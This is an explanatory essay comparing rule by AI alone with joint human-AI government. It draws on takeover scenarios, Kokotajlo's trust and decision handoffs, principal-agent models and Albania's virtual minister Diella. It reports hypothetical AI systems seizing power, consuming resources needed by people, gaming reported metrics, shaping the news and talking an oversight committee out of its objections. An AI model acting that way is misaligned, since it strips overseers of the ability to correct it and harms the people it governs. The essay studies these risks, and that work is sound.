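# Rule by AI alone and joint rule by humans and AI: how they differ and why joint rule may become AI rule

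## What it means for an AI to rule

Under rule by AI alone, AI systems make the most consequential decisions and humans have no part in making them. Under joint rule, also called hybrid rule, humans and AI systems both take part, in whatever proportion. Most writing on the subject treats both as future possibilities. The convergence claim is that the two differ less than they seem to, because joint rule already is rule by the AI systems involved, becomes it, or cannot be distinguished from it. Judging that claim first requires knowing what ruling consists of.

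In a hypothetical country, an AI system drafts all the laws, and a council of nine elected humans must sign each one before it takes effect. The council may send back any draft, but for years it has sent back none. Is this country ruled by the council, the AI, or both together?

If an AI system writes every law and a human council must approve each one, either could be said to rule. The council might approve the laws for quite different reasons. The system may draft what the council wants, as a good civil servant would. Or the members may no longer be able to follow the drafts, and sign because the last two hundred turned out well. They may even want to refuse, but the same system runs the electricity grid and the army's supplies, and nobody wants to find out what would happen if they did.

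Parts of this arrangement already exist. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler announced that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to help write its laws and to issue them up to 70 per cent faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the government's white paper on the plan lists human oversight among its principles. In the US Congress, staff and outside groups now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites a Politico report in which an adviser to the House's drafting lawyers complains that they spend longer repairing such bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. These lawyers still correct the drafts, unlike a council that signs whatever arrives, but their office has only 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of them with less than ten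 years' service, and it prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress.

### Power to act and power over others

AI systems can gain power without humans losing any. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what would have to be true for AI's gain to lead to a human loss. He first distinguishes power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done.

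Power-to can grow without anyone losing any. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. Power-over does not always disempower its subjects either. Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. But domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over others, always disempowers someone, because one party cannot hold such power unless another is subject to it.

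The distinction between domination and power-to defeats a quick argument for the convergence claim. According to that argument, whenever someone gains power, someone else loses it, and AI systems are going to be powerful, so humans will lose power. The first premise is true of domination, but the usual reasons for expecting powerful AI concern power-to: systems with goals will seek money, technology and whatever else is useful for almost any goal. The argument therefore uses "power" in two different senses. To repair it, one must show either that AI systems will come to dominate humans, or that humans will lose something as the systems gain and use their power-to. Humans could lose something in this second way even if the systems are not hostile, because resources such as land and ore are limited. Bales also takes from the sociologist Heinrich Popitz the observation that whoever poisons a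 forest determines what later generations can do with it.

It is less clear what makes power over people illegitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use the power against its subjects' interests or without regard to them. If an AI system directs thousands of people toward its own goals by paying them well, a strict view counts this as domination because the system does not use its power for their benefit, while a more lenient view may not, because they benefit anyway. Bales leans toward the stricter view. The choice matters for joint government because, on the lenient view, an AI system that drafts excellent laws for its own reasons may not dominate anyone.

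### Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. An AI system that controlled the army and could force the council to sign would dominate the council. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes the capacity to get food and shelter and to form friendships. AI systems that took over so much farmland that people went hungry would incapacitate those people without giving anyone an order. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way and humans have no say in it.

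The citizens of the council's country may eat well and live as they please, so they are not incapacitated, but they might be disenfranchised. Disenfranchisement here applies to humanity as a whole. If one human dictator decided everything, everyone else would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding. Disenfranchisement also comes in degrees. In a note, Bales mentions an intermingled civilisation of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control. This is a form of joint rule, and Bales treats it as similar to the galactic case. Bales adds that once such a society existed, the arrangement might even be just if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans, but this would not be a reason to want it beforehand.

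The definition leaves out the kind of AI influence to which joint rule is most vulnerable. If an AI system shapes what humans believe and want, and the humans then decide accordingly, Bales does not count the result as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. By that standard, a council that sincerely wants what its drafting system has led it to want still has its influence. Anyone who finds this hard to accept needs a wider definition of rule that also takes into account where the council's opinions came from.

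Bales's analysis is conditional on AI systems acquiring substantial power and not caring about human flourishing. He considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative. The radical outcomes mostly require a further assumption, that some systems have broad goals. For example, a trading system that aims to make money by any method and without a time limit might have a use for control of civilisation, while one that aims only to give advice on one stock within the next minute would not. Bales accepts that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but he doesn't analyse that possibility because he thinks it needs its own paper.

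### Power held and power used

The council has never used its veto, and the AI system, as far as anyone knows, has never threatened the council. Whether either has power over the other depends on whether unused power counts as power.

Republican political philosophers, above all Philip Pettit, think that one party can dominate another without ever interfering. On this view, as Hamilton (2025) describes it in *Digital Domination*, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only with the master's permission, and he probably adjusts his wishes to suit the master's. To be free, he would need what Pettit calls antipower, some means of holding the master to account. Oberman (2026), in *Individual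 Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, expresses the idea mathematically, measuring people's power by what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever an AI adviser tells them. Bales also counts the mere ability to interfere as domination, and thinks it fairly clear that very capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would have that ability, even if they never used it.

Hamilton also reports an objection from Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, and that government by algorithm could therefore leave people freer than government by officials with moods and prejudices. They concede that an algorithm may transmit the will of its makers. The objection is strongest for machines that apply fixed rules and weakens as systems come to pursue goals. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) are willing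 to treat an AI system as an entity that sets goals wherever its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without first establishing whether it is conscious.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment by what actually happens to people rather than by capacities. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same councillor. If the drafting system has convinced her of a false picture of the economy, she is disempowered by outcome, even though she is still free to refuse. If the system could remove her from office at any moment but never has, a republican would call her dominated, while a measure of outcomes might not count her as disempowered.

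Like the master's whip, the council's veto can have an effect without being used. If the system avoids proposing what the council would reject, the veto shapes every draft. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what gets decided, whoever holds the right. The council has formal authority, but the fact that it has signed every proposal is poor evidence about who has real authority.

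The British Crown has a far longer record of approvals. The monarch last refused Royal Assent, the approval of a bill that Parliament has passed, in 1708, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*. But the monarch can influence a bill before Parliament passes it, so three centuries of approvals don't prove that the monarch decides nothing. Under a separate procedure, Queen's consent, Elizabeth II saw bills that affected the Crown's interests before Parliament approved them. BBC News' *Queen shown legislation by convention, Buckingham Palace says* gives the Guardian's count of 1,062 such bills since 1952. Anne Twomey writes in The Conversation that in 1973 the Queen's solicitor met officials about a companies bill that might have revealed her shareholdings, and the government changed the draft. The palace answered that the monarch's role was purely formal and that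 she had blocked no legislation. But she had no need to block the companies bill after officials had changed it to suit her. Who decides in the council's case, then, depends largely on the exchanges between its members and the AI system before a draft exists.

### How many rulers, and at what level

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It may be human or artificial, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. It could even consist of many cultures that have come to share the same values, so the definition also allows a mixture of humans and machines. For example, a world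 council and the AI system that does its drafting could form a singleton together. The AI system would be a singleton by itself only if the council could no longer shut it down.

Control within such an arrangement can exist at several levels. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that one always ask who has control and of what. A council that orders poverty halved and lets the AI system write every clause has given up control of the drafting. It may still control the policy, provided it can find out whether poverty fell and change course if it did not. Chin and colleagues also argue that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence loses control of its cases in this way. Likewise, if the human members of a joint government lose influence, nobody might end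 up in control, which would be bad but would not be AI rule.

### Three readings of the convergence claim

People who say that joint rule amounts to AI rule may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

On the substance reading, joint rule is already AI rule, regardless of the constitution's wording. The test is whether the council would know which draft to refuse, and could refuse it, obtain a different one and live with the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which humans keep formal authority but have lost effective influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A council that could rebuild its own drafting staff within a year is not in that position, even if it signs every draft in the meantime.

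On the drift reading, joint rule is genuine at first and turns into AI rule over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes such a process, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking step by step, weakening human influence over the economy, culture and states. A snapshot of a government cannot confirm or refute this reading, because a council with full control today may be losing it, while one with only a small share may have kept that share for decades. Testing the reading requires knowing whether the council's amendments are getting rarer and its expert staff smaller, and whether anything counteracts these trends.

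On the indistinguishability reading, outsiders, or even the humans involved, cannot tell whether AI rules alone or jointly with humans. This could be true even if joint rule were genuine. Bostrom remarks that a machine singleton might be virtually undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions.

Weingast and Moran faced this problem in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), where they disputed the common view that American regulatory agencies had escaped from Congress's control. The usual evidence was that Congress seldom held hearings on the agencies and gave their budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention. Weingast and Moran pointed out that an agency under firm control would look the same, because an overseer with an effective punishment rarely has to use it. They instead compared the ratings that a liberal campaign group gave to the senators who oversaw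 the Federal Trade Commission with the Commission's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. The higher the senators' ratings, the larger the share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and the smaller the share under older statutes.

That finding is a correlation from one agency, but the same method should work for a council that uses an AI system. If the council rules, an election that replaces half its members should change what the system drafts. Agreement between the drafts and members' opinions is weaker evidence that the council rules if the system can shape those opinions. Newly elected members make the test more reliable because they bring views from outside, though less so if voters have been consulting the same system.

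Even people inside a government may not know who has influenced its laws. According to The Conversation, a British parliamentary committee reported in 2014 that it had no evidence that the consent process had ever altered legislation, four decades after officials had changed the companies bill for the Queen.

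## The forms of rule by AI alone and of joint rule

Joint rule and rule by AI alone could each take several forms. In one form of joint rule, a council signs an AI system's drafts. The forms differ in who holds office, who has real authority, whether one AI system is in charge or many, whose goals the government serves, and whether humans could take power back if they wanted to.

The answers can vary independently. Either a president or an AI system may hold office while the other makes the decisions. An AI ruler might serve people well or badly, whether or not they can remove it. Whether a political order is AI rule or joint rule depends only on who has real authority. The other answers matter for how people would fare under it and how long it would last.

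Saying that "humans" could take power back can mislead, because this may be true of only one person. If one general can shut down the system that runs a country, and nobody else can get near it, power can return to a human, but the other citizens are no better placed than before.

### Rule by AI alone

In the best-known story of AI takeover, a single system improves itself until it surpasses humans at every task, in a world otherwise much like today's. Nobody else has a comparable system, so it rules alone. In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared this "brain-in-a-box" scenario with six others, using three variables: speed (whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow in steps), the number of systems that take over, and alignment (how well the systems' goals match what people want). A system can be misaligned because it faithfully pursues a badly chosen target its makers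 trained it on, or because it picked up some unrelated goal in training.

The speed at which AI comes to power affects the number of rulers. Suppose AI research becomes a hundred times faster while ideas spread between laboratories as slowly as they do now. A laboratory one year ahead then has what would today be a century's lead, and its system could probably defeat every rival. If everything speeds up together, including the spread of ideas, a one-year lead becomes as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today. Clarke and Martin expect something in between, so faster progress makes a single ruler more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

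Several AI systems could also rule together. In the "flash economy", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. Each runs a large part of some industry and tries to maximise its output. In the first year, many people get free housing and food, and the systems influence the news to make things look even better. By the second year, everyone depends on the machine economy, states that try to slow it down fall behind, and the factories are too well defended to attack. Eventually the systems use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die.

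Whether such systems are many rulers or one depends on how well their agreement holds. With a permanent, enforceable treaty, they could count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If the treaty is weak, the systems compete, and people might gain by playing one off against another or lose whatever one of the systems could profitably take from them.

An indifferent ruler can be as deadly as a hostile one. The systems in the flash economy aren't hostile to people, but producing their output takes water that people also need. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI. In "conquerors", AI systems get rid of humanity because they regard it as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Two gentler outcomes are "zookeeper", in which an AI keeps some humans alive much as people keep animals, and "descendants", in which AI systems replace humanity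 so gracefully that people come to see them as worthy heirs.

Bad measurement can have similar effects. In a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano, one of several that Clarke and Martin compare, people let AI systems run law enforcement, companies and logistics. The systems are trained to reduce reported crime or raise reported life satisfaction, so they pursue good reports, which become less and less accurate. The takeover has no particular date. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone at perhaps one half, because with a wide enough set of measures it would be hard to cause extinction without making the measured results worse.

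People might also do well under AI rule. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" runs society openly, by strict rules that most people accept. His "protector god" intervenes so discreetly that people feel in control of their lives and many doubt that it exists. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised, including criticism of the biases in that material, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would learn what citizens want from their votes or data, but would decide for itself which wishes deserve weight.

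Lechterman uses the algocrat to test the usual defences of democracy. Some people value democracy only because it tends to bring peace, prosperity and respect for rights. They would have to accept a moral duty to hand over power to a machine that brought more of these, if it was unbiased, safe from hackers and unlikely to manipulate anyone. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas kings and oligarchs rank above their subjects. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against an algocrat, which would not live among people as a member of society or claim any privileges. But people could no longer see their laws as their own work. Some philosophers count that as a serious loss, and Lechterman finds it unclear how much it should weigh against a dramatic reduction in injustice.

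A republican would object on other grounds. The algocrat could override any citizen's wishes, so everyone would live by its permission, like the slave of a kind master. This would be true even if the algocrat took no luxuries for itself. People would also need a way to know that the machine deserved to rule. If they could check its record and dismiss it, they would still have a share in ruling, so the order would be joint.

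Clarke and Martin's scheme leaves out a benevolent guardian, because they define an AI takeover as a situation in which the systems making the most consequential decisions have goals that are undesirable by human standards. It also leaves out joint rule. A reader objected that takeover shades gradually into an economy where humans and AI systems trade and cooperate, and that critics who now think the largest technology companies are too powerful are repeating what people once said about IBM, Standard Oil and the railroads. One of the two authors replied that the outcomes probably fall into two clusters, because people either keep control of the future or lose more and more of it. This author expected worse than Standard Oil because some of the new actors would be nonhuman and would seek power. So this version of the prediction that joint rule is unstable depends on AI systems seeking power,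 which not everyone expects.

### Joint rule

Discussions of who will hold power often focus on two outcomes, in which either one human or one rogue AI seizes it. In a comment on one such comparison, Drake Thomas thought there was a good chance that neither would happen and listed several other futures. In most of them, both humans and AI systems make some of the decisions.

Giving a human ruler an AI adviser would change present governments least, because the ruler keeps the office and may ignore the advice. Han, who writes about AI in democratic government, sorts AI systems into four categories by whether their inputs come from citizens and whether their outputs carry legal or other authority. Han would call an adviser "unbinding" because its advice carries no such authority. A machine that turned citizens' stated preferences directly into law would be democratic and binding, while one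 that made law from its own economic forecasts would be undemocratic and binding. Either would be unbinding if it only made recommendations to a parliament. Han thinks some undemocratic binding systems could concentrate power in a few hands, while advisers could help citizens learn about policy and take a fuller part in government.

Han's second question concerns formal authority. Suppose a president has followed an AI adviser's every recommendation for ten years and has dismissed the staff who could have produced a different one. The recommendations are still not legally binding, but in practice the adviser may be making the decisions. The scheme is therefore better suited to comparing proposals for new institutions than to determining who rules an existing one.

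AI advisers make recommendations for humans to act on, whereas AI administrators would themselves pay the pensions, run the railways and award the contracts, while a human committee set the policy and heard complaints. The committee could review only a small share of the decisions. If the systems made 10,000 decisions a day, and each of nine members spent eight hours reviewing them at ten minutes apiece, the committee would get through 432, or about 4 per cent. Its authority would then depend on whether it reviewed the right 4 per cent, and on whether it chose them itself. Thomas lists a future in which the AI systems obey the rules and particular humans remain nominally in charge, but affairs are so complicated that most decisions get no meaningful oversight. This would be a decision handoff, in which AI systems make the important decisions in practice, and it could happen without any system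 cheating.

A small group could rule through AI systems after taking power legally or in a coup that the systems made possible. Thomas mentions the US government and the shareholders of an AI company as groups that might control the future, and also mentions one person who gains enormous power through trade and agreements to which everyone involved consents. In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine a superintelligent machine and use it to produce technology and wealth. The scenario covers control by either a world parliament or a single tyrant, although the difference would matter greatly to citizens.

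If a group of people rules using AI systems that only carry out orders, this is still human rule. But a group that has replaced its soldiers and civil servants with AI systems relies on those systems for force and for information about what is happening. The systems then have a part in the group's decisions, even if no one intended this.

AI systems might also sit in an institution alongside humans. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with similar ambitions. No such candidate had won an election when Lechterman wrote about them. In a 2021 survey by IE University, which Lechterman reports, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Lechterman objects to chatbot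 politicians because the job involves far more than answering questions and casting votes. Politicians also bargain with each other, manage staff, sit on committees and meet the people their decisions affect. Lechterman grants that an advanced AI agent, unlike a chatbot, might do the whole job better than most humans.

The physicist César Hidalgo would instead give every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, and let the bots negotiate legislation. Lechterman classes this proposal with the electoral chatbots as "augmented electoral democracy", since both change how citizens are represented. With bots, laws could reflect in detail what everyone wants, whereas a vote records only a choice between candidates. But politicians may know more about policy than the people they represent, and they have to compete for everyone's approval. Citizens with more education and spare time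 might train better bots. And bots that bargain in private leave out the public debate in which people test and sometimes drop their opinions.

It is harder to say whether "data democracy" is joint rule. Lechterman takes the idea from Jamie Susskind, who imagines a central system that uses data on people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates to work out what they want. In Susskind's version politicians use the results, so humans still decide. Lechterman considers going further and letting a supercomputer choose and carry out the policies. Citizens would then influence every law through their data without deciding any. If someone bought cigarettes every day but wanted to stop, their purchases would still count as evidence in favour of cigarettes. Unless citizens could correct or overrule the system, it would be ruling alone, however much it knew about them.

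All three of Lechterman's routes (augmented elections, data democracy and algocracy) begin with people deliberately adopting AI to govern better. None covers a state that gradually comes to depend on its AI systems without intending to, or a company that becomes more powerful than the state.

Humans and AI systems could also divide power without sharing a government. Thomas describes a world of many human and AI actors who respect one another's property and pursue their own ends in negotiated regions of space and time. Nobody controls most of the resources. Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" is similar, with separate zones for machines, for humans and for both. In either world, humans keep their share only as long as far more capable AI systems have a reason to respect it.

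In all these forms, one can tell how many parties there are. That becomes difficult if humans merge with machines, for instance through brain implants or as uploads (computer copies of human minds) joined to AI systems. To find out who has real authority, one would then have to look at what happens inside a single mind. The researcher Hugo de Garis calls people who want this merger Cyborgists, and places them between those who want to build godlike machines and those who want to prevent it.

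The table compares the nine main forms. Some are defined by how many AIs rule ("one ruling AI" and "many AIs") and others by the ruler's goals (the guardian and the hostile or indifferent ruler), so a single order can match one row of each kind.

| Form | Who holds office | Who has real authority | One AI or many | Whose goals it serves | Can humans take power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI alone:** one ruling AI | The AI, human figureheads or nobody | The AI | One | Depends on the AI | Only if the AI lets them |
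| **AI alone:** many AIs | The AIs, human figureheads or nobody | The AIs, by competition or treaty | Many | Those of the strongest, or a compromise | Perhaps, if the AIs are divided |
| **AI alone:** benevolent guardian | Usually the AI; nobody if it hides | The AI | Usually one | Humanity's, as the AI judges them | Only if the AI lets them |
| **AI alone:** hostile or indifferent ruler | Anyone or nobody | The AI or AIs | Either | The AI's own | No |
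| **Joint:** human ruler with an AI adviser | The human | The human, the adviser or both | Usually one | The ruler's, if the advice is honest | Yes, while the ruler can manage without the adviser |
| **Joint:** human committee over AI administrators | The committee | Depends on what the committee can check | Usually many | The public's, as the committee sees them | Yes, while humans can do the work or reassign it |
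| **Joint:** small group ruling through AI | The group or its figureheads | The group, while the AI obeys | Either | The group's | The group can; other people probably cannot |
| **Joint:** shared institutions with AI members | Humans and AIs | Whoever can win votes or bargains | Usually many | A compromise among the members | Depends on the rules and on who can enforce them |
| **Joint:** humans merged with machines | The merged people | Hard to assign to either part | Either | A blend of both | Only if the parts can separate |

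A government may also move from one row to another. Thomas thinks it fairly likely that many of the listed futures eventually converge on something like one coherent nonhuman agent pursuing its ends across the universe, once the parties have negotiated and reflected on their values for long enough. This is the drift reading of the convergence claim on a very long timescale. Thomas adds that the starting conditions might still matter a lot, presumably because the final agent's aims would result from the bargains that produced it.

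### An AI that carries out one person's values

One future on Thomas's list is hard to classify as either rule by AI alone or joint rule. In it, someone builds an AI system to put their own values into effect, the system takes over, and its maker can no longer control it. For example, a rich vegetarian might spend years teaching a system what she cares about. Once in power, it closes every slaughterhouse, as she wished. If she changes her mind about meat ten years later, she can't make the system reopen them.

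The order serves a human's goals, or at least the goals she had when she gave up control. But by the definition used here it is rule by AI alone, because the system makes all the decisions and neither she nor anyone else can take power back. Similarly, the instructions in a woman's will can bind her family's trustees for decades, but even if they follow every word, the trustees are the ones who run the estate.

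If the system instead follows whatever values she currently holds, the slaughterhouses will reopen when she changes her mind. That would show that she has influence, just as a change in the drafts after an election changed a council's membership would show that the council had influence. But she would have this influence only as long as the system kept consulting her, and she could not force it to. If she could also give orders that the system had to obey, she would be a dictator with the system as her instrument.

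So a single seizure of power can start as a human takeover and become AI rule when the maker loses her last means of correcting the system. By Bales's measure, humanity becomes disenfranchised at that moment, because until then a human was still deciding. It is unclear whether the case meets Clarke and Martin's definition, which requires goals that are undesirable by human standards, because the maker's goals are desirable by the standards of at least one human.

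Her subjects might not notice the change, since they had no say before it either, but it would still matter to them. A dictator grows old, needs allies and can sometimes be persuaded. And if the system learned her values slightly wrong, she could notice and correct the mistake while she was in charge, but nobody could afterwards.

Thomas also lists a single superintelligent system that has decisive control but is strongly committed, among its other values, to listening to people and acting on its understanding of what they collectively prefer. Human wishes would affect nearly everything such a system did. If those wishes always prevailed when they conflicted with its other values, and people could verify and enforce this, humans and the system would rule jointly. If the system treated them as one consideration among several, it would rule alone, though people would still influence its decisions.

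### Albania's AI minister

In Albania, an AI system has a minister's title, but humans run it. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use the government's online services. It runs on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft supplies, and AKSHI designed the instructions that guide its answers. That September, a presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister for AI, and Diella received the title. Rama promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption.

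Diella first addressed parliament in a video, in which the avatar said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Rama gave it the floor and said the decree had made him responsible for Diella. Opposition members banged their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

Thirty-nine of those members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure with powers that had no basis in the constitution or in law. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, and the decrees remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). The court held that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable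 for them.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November, and Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes from them. The court let the decrees stand because Diella, the virtual minister, is not legally a minister. It reasoned that Diella is a computer program with no legal capacity or rights, so the constitutional rules about who may become a minister do not apply. It described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement, and neither an office-holder nor a ministry. It also found that the decrees have legal effects only for the prime minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

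The title is still in use. On 17 November "Minister Diella" presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026), Rama announced that everything now goes through Diella. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that he also promised a second virtual assistant, named Gjoni. It is less clear what going through Diella involves. In August the government had still not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, though it had promised that the decisions would be auditable, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

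The investigation in that headline concerns AKSHI. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and have charged its director and deputy director. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. According to IntelliNews, nobody has been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. Still, an AI system that judges bids by rules officials wrote, on computers they control, is only as independent as those officials. If they are corrupt, the system's title may help them pass off their own choices as the machine's.

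For now, Diella looks like a case of human rule under an AI's name. Rama answers for it, AKSHI runs it, and the government could presumably withdraw the title as easily as it gave it. The court's ruling settles only who has formal authority. Under that ruling, Diella is one of Han's unbinding systems, because the power to award a contract stays with human officials. But if every bid passed through the system, and officials signed whatever ranking it produced because checking one would take weeks, the system would be choosing the contractors, within whatever instructions its operators had given it. Finding out whether this is happening would require knowing how often officials overturn a ranking and whether they can explain to a losing bidder why it lost.

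## How an adviser can decide while a human keeps the final word

An official who approves a ranking because checking it would take weeks still has the right to refuse it. How much control that right gives the official depends on what the official knows and what would happen after a refusal. Economists and political scientists modeled both long before AI advisers existed.

### The king and the Vizier

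Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. A trust handoff has happened once AI systems could take over if they chose to, and humans must rely on them not to. A decision handoff has happened once the systems make the important decisions in practice, even if humans still approve them. On a small scale, a programmer who lets Claude write most of a program, and would not notice a security hole in it, has handed over some trust. If the programmer also accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd at a two-second glance, they have handed over some decisions too.

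*AI 2027* describes large-scale versions of this. By September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 work inside a fictional company, OpenBrain. They advise its leaders, help run its network security and are about to design their own successor. If they are disloyal, the company is lost, and perhaps the world, so the trust handoff has happened. But executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders for months, and the systems obey, so humans still make the decisions. In the scenario's gentler ending, the decision handoff has happened too by July 2028. A superintelligent system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart and carries it out, while a human Oversight Committee raises no objection. Its members used to object, but each time the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

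Kokotajlo recognises a decision handoff by asking whose mind an outsider would need to study. For example, a child king trusts his Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, and he could overrule the Vizier at any time. But anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban the new religion or reform its taxes would need to study the Vizier and could mostly ignore the king.

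This test can be used even if the king and the Vizier never openly disagree, which is useful because we learn so little from a long run of approvals. But it can miss the influence of a king whose known hatred of war keeps the Vizier from ever proposing one. As with a council after an election, it is safer to ask whether the forecast would change if the king's opinions changed and the Vizier's did not.

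Either handoff can happen without the other. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board, plot against its members or refuse to leave. The board could trust this person completely and still be right not to hire them, because they take bigger risks than the board likes or would lead the charity in a direction it doesn't want. Likewise, an honest and obedient AI system might be safe to have around but a bad choice to put in charge. The reverse case, in which AI systems make all the big decisions but could not take over if they tried, would need extremely good controls, and Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine.

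Kokotajlo expects the people who run AI programmes to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. For a while, humans might still approve each decision, mostly getting in the way, even though the systems could already seize power. One reply to the post sets a higher bar for handing over decisions, arguing that a full handoff would go well only if the systems were wise about questions whose answers are very hard to check, such as what an AI company's safety strategy should be, and were really trying to answer them well.

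Another commenter, Onni, finds both notions vague. They are matters of degree, as Kokotajlo concedes in the post, yet people talk about "the handoff" as an event with a date. The post suggests having AIs watch one another to avoid a trust handoff, then describes a very similar system as an extreme form of trust handoff. So someone who thinks a trust handoff is inevitable and someone who thinks it should never happen may not disagree.

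Onni also points out that shareholders similarly depend on workers. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders. Yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to the working class. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and admitted to being somewhat dissatisfied with the terms, but did not concede that they were untestable.

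The comparison weakens any direct inference from "they could all take over together" to "they are in charge". Shareholders are protected because millions of workers with different interests would have to act at once, despite strong incentives not to. Acting together might be much easier for thousands of copies of a single AI system. Onni therefore suggests asking how much oversight there is, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among competing ones.

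Another reply proposes a third kind, "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The commenter thinks this starts to look like a disguised decision handoff. The result of the Vizier test is unclear here, because an outsider could predict the president's choices by studying the president's mind, but much of its content came from Agent-4.

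### Approval without knowledge

Shareholders have limited control over their boards, top executives may dominate those boards, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from cases like these and ask when someone without the right to decide makes the decision in practice.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates. Doing nothing is worth zero to both. At least one project would be very bad for the boss, and at least one would be very bad for the subordinate, so neither would choose blindly. When they investigate, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e.

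If the boss has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. She has the right to refuse, but refusing would leave her with nothing, and choosing a project herself might end in disaster. If neither has learned the payoffs, no project goes ahead.

When a human is the boss and an AI is the subordinate, the AI decides whenever it knows the payoffs and the human does not, which happens in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

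| | E = 0.9, e = 0.5 | E = 0.05, e = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 90% | 5% |
| AI adviser decides | 5% | 94% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 5% | 1% |

The human has exactly the same legal powers in both columns.

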